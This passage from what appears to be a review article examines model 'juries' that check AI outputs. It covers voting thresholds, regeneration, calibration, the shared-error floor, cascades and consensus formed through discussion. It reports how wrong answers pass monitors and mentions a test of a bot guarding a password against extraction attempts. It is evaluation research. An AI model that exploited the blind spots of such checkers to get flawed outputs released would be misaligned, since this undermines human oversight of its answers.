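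Bassett and colleagues removed the average difference between jurors' and doctors' scores by calibrating the jurors against 330 specialist scores. For each juror and each scale, they fitted a rising curve that converts the juror's score into the one doctors would give on average. The curves raised the scores but the maximum stayed at 5, so the variation from the best AI model to the worst shrank from 29% to 13%.

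*PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that talk to patients, found the same strictness in another jury. The jury's scores were within one point of licensed clinicians' scores in 79% of cases for clinical safety and 93% for conversational quality, but its safety scores averaged 0.95 points lower. The paper calls this "a desirable direction for an evaluation standard". That is reasonable for ranking systems before launch, but a jury this strict would withhold many replies that a clinician would have approved if it were used to block replies to patients.

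### Asking the same model again and again

A panel can also consist of copies of one model, whose answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random. Watts and Sokol (2026) use such copies in a method they call repeated checking with regeneration, described in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*.

1. A generator writes an answer.
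2. *n* checkers each approve or reject it, without seeing the others' votes.
3. If at least *k* approve, the program releases the answer. Otherwise the generator writes a new one and the checkers vote again.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem, and then a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer. The model ended up with a wrong answer 62 times out of 100. A single checker, also GPT-4o-mini, approved 73% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones.

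Suppose the program requires three approvals from six checkers. If the votes are independent, it releases 95% of right answers and 10.6% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 380 are right and 361 of them get through, while 620 are wrong and 66 get through. The failure rate, or the share of released answers that are wrong, is then 66/427, or about 15%. In the experiment it was 15.6%. (The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but its own formula would then predict a failure rate of under 4%. Its published prediction of 15.5% fits a threshold of three.)

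The second experiment used a customer-service bot that had to keep a password secret from a user trying to extract it. The checkers rejected 137 of 1,137 replies. Only one of those rejections was wrong, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% of the good replies. The checkers passed 32 of the 168 bad replies, a false-accept rate of 19%, so 3.2% of the released replies were bad.

In the first experiment, each released answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one and took an average of 2.4 drafts, so a user would have to wait through two or three rounds of writing and voting.

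Watts and Sokol claim that as the number of checkers and the threshold rise together, the failure rate should fall exponentially with cost. For the mathematics problem, their simpler estimate is one failure in a trillion at 50 times the cost of an unchecked answer.

The objection about correlated errors partly applies to the simple estimate. The votes on any one answer are independent, because each checker makes its own random choices. But the estimate also assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to win a checker's approval, and some are more convincing than others. A second estimate, which uses a separate approval rate for each sampled answer, raises the cost of reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion to 109 times that of an unchecked answer. For the password bot, the cost rises from 41 times to 160 times.

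Even the second estimate covers only the kinds of mistake that turned up among the 100 sampled answers for the mathematics problem, or 50 for the password bot. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an error that the checkers can't detect, so they approve it as often as a right answer. A sample of 50 answers would miss such an error 95% of the time. Adding checkers couldn't bring the failure rate below about 0.1%, because more copies of the model only give a more exact measurement of how often it approves an answer, even when it is wrong to approve it.

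The mathematical proof rules this case out by assuming that the answer with the highest approval rate is safe. It needs this assumption because a strict enough threshold lets almost nothing else through. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this when the number of possible answers is enormous, and they advise anyone with a high-stakes use to measure the failure rate directly. Confirming a failure rate as low as one in 1,000 takes several thousand released answers with known labels, and no realistic test could confirm a rate of one in a trillion.

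The checkers could also come from other model families, which would catch errors that only one family overlooks. Some errors would still get through, since Kohli's nine judges came from seven families and all got the same 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items wrong.

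## Juries that solve the problem themselves

In the other jury design, jurors check an answer by solving the problem themselves. Each model works without seeing the candidate answer or the other jurors' work, and a program finds the answer that most of them reached. This design doesn't need an answer key, but it does need a way to tell whether two answers match, such as the software used to compare mathematics answers with a key.

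Most of the evidence so far comes from one preprint, posted in July 2026 by an independent researcher, *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026).

### Choosing among twelve answers

The model Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to every problem in seven benchmarks. Liu then compared three ways of picking one of the 12.

- *Repeated sampling* picks the most common answer among the 12.
- *Self-scoring* has the model rate each of its own solutions from 0 to 10 and picks the highest.
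- *The jury* consists of DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each solves the problem once, and the program picks the candidate that matches the most jurors. Ties go to the answer that is more common among the 12.

The last column of the table counts the problems for which at least one of the 12 candidates was right, so no method can beat it.

| Benchmark | Problems | Repeated sampling | Self-scoring | Jury | Best possible |
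|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench (harder competitions) | 674 | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 1,319 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 198 | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
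| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge, ten options) | 1,000 | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

On AIME 2024, the jury picked a right answer whenever there was one. But its 20-point lead over repeated sampling is only 6 problems out of 30. Liu calculates a 0.001 probability of such a lead arising by luck, but the method is unreliable for samples this small. An exact test on six wins and no losses gives about 0.016.

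The 7-point gain on OlympiadBench is sturdier because it comes from 674 problems. Elsewhere the gains are small. The lead on GPQA is not statistically significant, and the one on AIME 2025 is two problems. (Another table in the paper gives the same jury 33.3% on AIME 2025, which would be no gain at all.)

Part of the lead on AIME 2024 probably comes from having stronger jurors. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the candidates instead of Qwen, repeated sampling alone scored 63.3%. To separate juror strength from the effect of mixing models, Liu compared mixed panels with panels made of one model's repeated answers, averaged over the same four models. The mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, but hardly differed on AIME 2025 and GPQA. These comparisons are with the average model, and Liu acknowledges that the jury does not beat its best member when the members are very unequal.

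Developers can also train a model to score solutions. Liu tested four such verifiers, all specialised in mathematics. The best of them tied with the jury on AIME 2024. On MATH-500 it scored 95.6%, 1 point below the jury, but that difference could be due to chance. On GPQA all four did worse than repeated sampling. In mathematics, the jury is about as good as the best of these verifiers, and it needs no training data.

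Training can also use the jurors' answer in place of an answer key. A small Qwen model gained 4.5 points on MATH-500 when the training program kept solutions that matched a panel's answer. It gained 5.5 points with real answer keys and 1.5 with its own most common answer. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### Why wrong answers scatter or collide

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so two jurors who make different mistakes will rarely arrive at the same wrong number. Even two matching answers are therefore good evidence that the answer is right. When a question has four options, wrong jurors often pick the same one, and on a yes-or-no question they always do. Panels that grade an answer as correct or incorrect are answering a yes-or-no question, which makes their few effective votes more of a problem.

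Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 legal questions with four options each. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, whereas two random guesses among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. More accurate jurors may not help much, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they are more accurate or come from the same developer.

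### The shared-error floor

If every juror gives the same wrong answer, nothing in the votes reveals it. Liu calls the frequency of such cases the *shared-error floor* and calculates it from the jurors' average accuracy *a*, the correlation *ρ* between their errors, and the probability *s* that a wrong juror gives the most popular wrong answer. For *M* jurors,

$$\text{floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

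Take three jurors with an accuracy of 0.7, an error correlation of 0.25 and a shared-mistake rate of 0.5. Then *k* is 3, and the product is

$$\frac{0.9}{3}\times\frac{1.9}{4}\times\frac{2.9}{5} = 0.30\times 0.475\times 0.58 = 0.083$$

Each juror is wrong on 30% of problems. When one is wrong, the problem is probably hard, so a second is wrong 47.5% of the time. When both are wrong, the third is wrong 58% of the time. All three are therefore wrong on 8.3% of problems. They all give the popular wrong answer in 0.5³ = 12.5% of those cases, so the floor is about 1.0%, compared with 0.3³ × 0.5³, or about 0.3%, if their errors were independent.

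On a yes-or-no question, *s* is 1 and the floor is the full 8.3%. A fourth juror would lower it only to 5.4%, whereas when *s* is 0.5, a fourth juror would lower the floor from 1.0% to 0.3%.

The formula assumes a single popular wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, where wrong jurors split between several options, it predicts a floor of 41.1%, but the measured floor was 14.3%. A version that allows several popular wrong answers predicts 15.5%. Estimating the inputs for either version requires a few hundred labelled problems, although running the jury requires none.

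The next table shows the measured floors for a panel of four, the three jurors plus Qwen3-235B. If a program releases the panel's answer only when all four agree, a false alarm is a right answer it withholds and a false accept is a wrong answer it releases. Both rates follow from the accuracies Liu reports.

| Benchmark | Floor | All four agree | False alarms | False accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
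| AIME 2024 | 0% | 33% | 52% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 20% | 54% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 0.4% | 85% | 12% | 9% |
| GSM8K | 1.4% | 94% | 5% | about 50% |
| GPQA | 3.0% | 13% | 73% | 5% |
| OlympiadBench | 4.0% | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14.3% | 48% | 26% | 26% |

The floor is a share of all problems, so it can look small when mistakes are rare. On GSM8K the panel's answer was wrong on about 36 problems, but all four models gave the same wrong answer on about half of them. The floor is near zero on AIME and MATH-500, but it is higher on OlympiadBench, which is also competition mathematics, than on GPQA.

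The GPQA and MMLU-Pro figures need some caution because the grading may have marked right answers wrong. The panel scored 37% and 46%, far below what these models usually achieve. Liu examined the six GPQA problems where all four models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. In two, the models were right and had only formatted the answer differently. In a third, they gave 1,900 kJ/mol where the key has 11.44 kJ/g, which is the same quantity per gram. Others were real shared mistakes, such as a particle accelerator problem where all four made the same assumption and counted 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. Liu does not report inspecting the 143 MMLU-Pro cases in this way.

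### Asking two jurors before four

Liu also tested a cascade in which two models solve every problem and the other two join only if the first two disagree.

| Benchmark | First two alone | Cascade | Escalated | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.1% | 97.3% | 3% | 2.07 |
| MATH-500 | 92.0% | 95.6% | 11% | 2.22 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 70.0% | 60% | 3.20 |
| GPQA | 31.3% | 36.9% | 70% | 3.40 |

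The cascade was as accurate as the full panel on all of these. This is not very surprising, because two jurors who agree already have half of the four votes, and the other two can at most produce a tie. The cascade saved 45% of the calls on MATH-500 but only 15% on GPQA, where the models rarely agreed.

However, agreement between two jurors is weaker evidence than agreement among four. Two jurors from the worked example would share a wrong answer on 3.6% of problems, and four would on 0.3%. The cascade suits a user who wants the most common answer cheaply, but not one who relies on unanimity to filter out errors.

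### Solving costs more than grading, up to a point

Each juror in this design writes a full solution, while a grader reads one and returns a short verdict. At Fable 5's launch prices, a 5,000-token solution costs 25 cents to write and 5 cents to read. Three jurors therefore cost 75 cents, compared with about 15 cents for three graders reading one candidate solution.

But the solvers' fee stays the same however many candidates there are. Grading five candidates would cost 75 cents, the same as solving, and grading 12 would cost $1.80. Solving is therefore an expensive way to check a single reply but a fairly cheap way to choose among many.

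The delay is harder to reduce. At 100 tokens a second, a juror needs 50 seconds to write 5,000 tokens, while GPT-6 Astra took about two seconds to give a short verdict. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a way to use a second model that needs less computation. The second model reads the candidate answer in a single pass without writing anything, and a program averages the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the answer's tokens. A low average counts as disagreement. With this method, however, the second model doesn't reach its own answer independently.

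### Agreement reached by discussion

Jurors that compare answers before voting may agree without being right. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested this in October with eight small models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each agent estimated the probability that a claim was true, saw another agent's estimate and revised its own.

Groups built on four of the eight models ended up rating false claims as probably true, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. After eight rounds, groups of 12 Qwen2.5-7B agents gave the false claims an average probability of 73%, and Gemma-3-4B groups gave them 79%. Groups built on the other four models rated the claims as probably false, and Llama-3.1-8B groups gave them 14%. The two smallest models raised their estimates about as much for false claims as for true ones, so their agents were agreeing with each other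 rather than weighing evidence. In simulations of 10,000 agents, such small shifts added up until nearly every agent was confident.

The group tests used only two false claims, and the agents exchanged numbers without reasons, so stronger models that could argue might do better. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models, including Claude Haiku and Kimi-K2.6, judge whether pieces of code were correct and then read each other's verdicts and reasons. On the 291 pieces for which every judge gave a readable verdict throughout, one round of discussion raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy went from 91.8% to 92.4%.

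Before the discussion, a program that flagged every split vote would have caught 16 of the panel's 24 wrong verdicts, but also flagged 60% of the right ones. After three rounds, all 22 remaining wrong verdicts were unanimous, so the program would have caught none. When Shu asked each judge to look again on its own, unanimity rose by about 80% as much as it had with discussion. Any program that uses disagreement as a warning should therefore record the first verdicts.

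Discussion doesn't seem to improve accuracy much. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a model. For Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1%, a vote on separate answers 76.9%, and the best form of debate 73.8%. Voting's lead over debate came entirely from an arithmetic test, but for Llama-3.1-8B, voting stayed ahead even with that test excluded.

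Discussion can help when the jurors know different things. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, used puzzles in which each agent holds some of the clues, so a majority can start out wrong and still recover by sharing them. In their model, recovery is possible only if the share of dissenting agents who go along with the majority stays below

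$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

Here *γ* is how much more often agents who meet dissent switch from wrong to right than from right to wrong. *a* is how often an agent who goes along with the majority also gives the majority's answer when asked separately. If *γ* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.3, the limit is 40%. Telling agents not to withhold dissent increased the gain from discussion. Jurors who all read the same question have less to gain from discussion because they have no hidden clues to share.

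### Outputs that nobody can count

Vote-counting software must be able to tell when two answers are the same. For code, it can compare behaviour instead of text. For each of 164 programming tasks, Liu ran the four jurors' programs on about 25 inputs and grouped the programs whose outputs were identical. When all four agreed, the chosen program passed the benchmark's tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when they disagreed. Flagging the disagreements would have caught 8 of the 15 wrong programs and raised false alarms on 6% of the right ones.

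By contrast, two good essays or two good replies to an upset customer never match. Manrique and colleagues could count votes on their multiple-choice questions, but for the 737 questions with written answers they had to use model judges and a reference answer.

This kind of jury is also poorly suited to checking actions. Several jurors can each work out what refund a customer is owed, and a program can compare the amounts. But to check how an agent made the refund, each juror would need its own copy of the shop's systems to act in. Even then, comparing the final records would have the same weakness as any end-state check.

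The jurors also have to be able to solve the problem. On AIME 2025, all four agreed on only 6 of 30 problems. Some answers are far easier to check than to find. For example, anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying the two large primes, but jurors who solve the problem themselves have to find those primes first.
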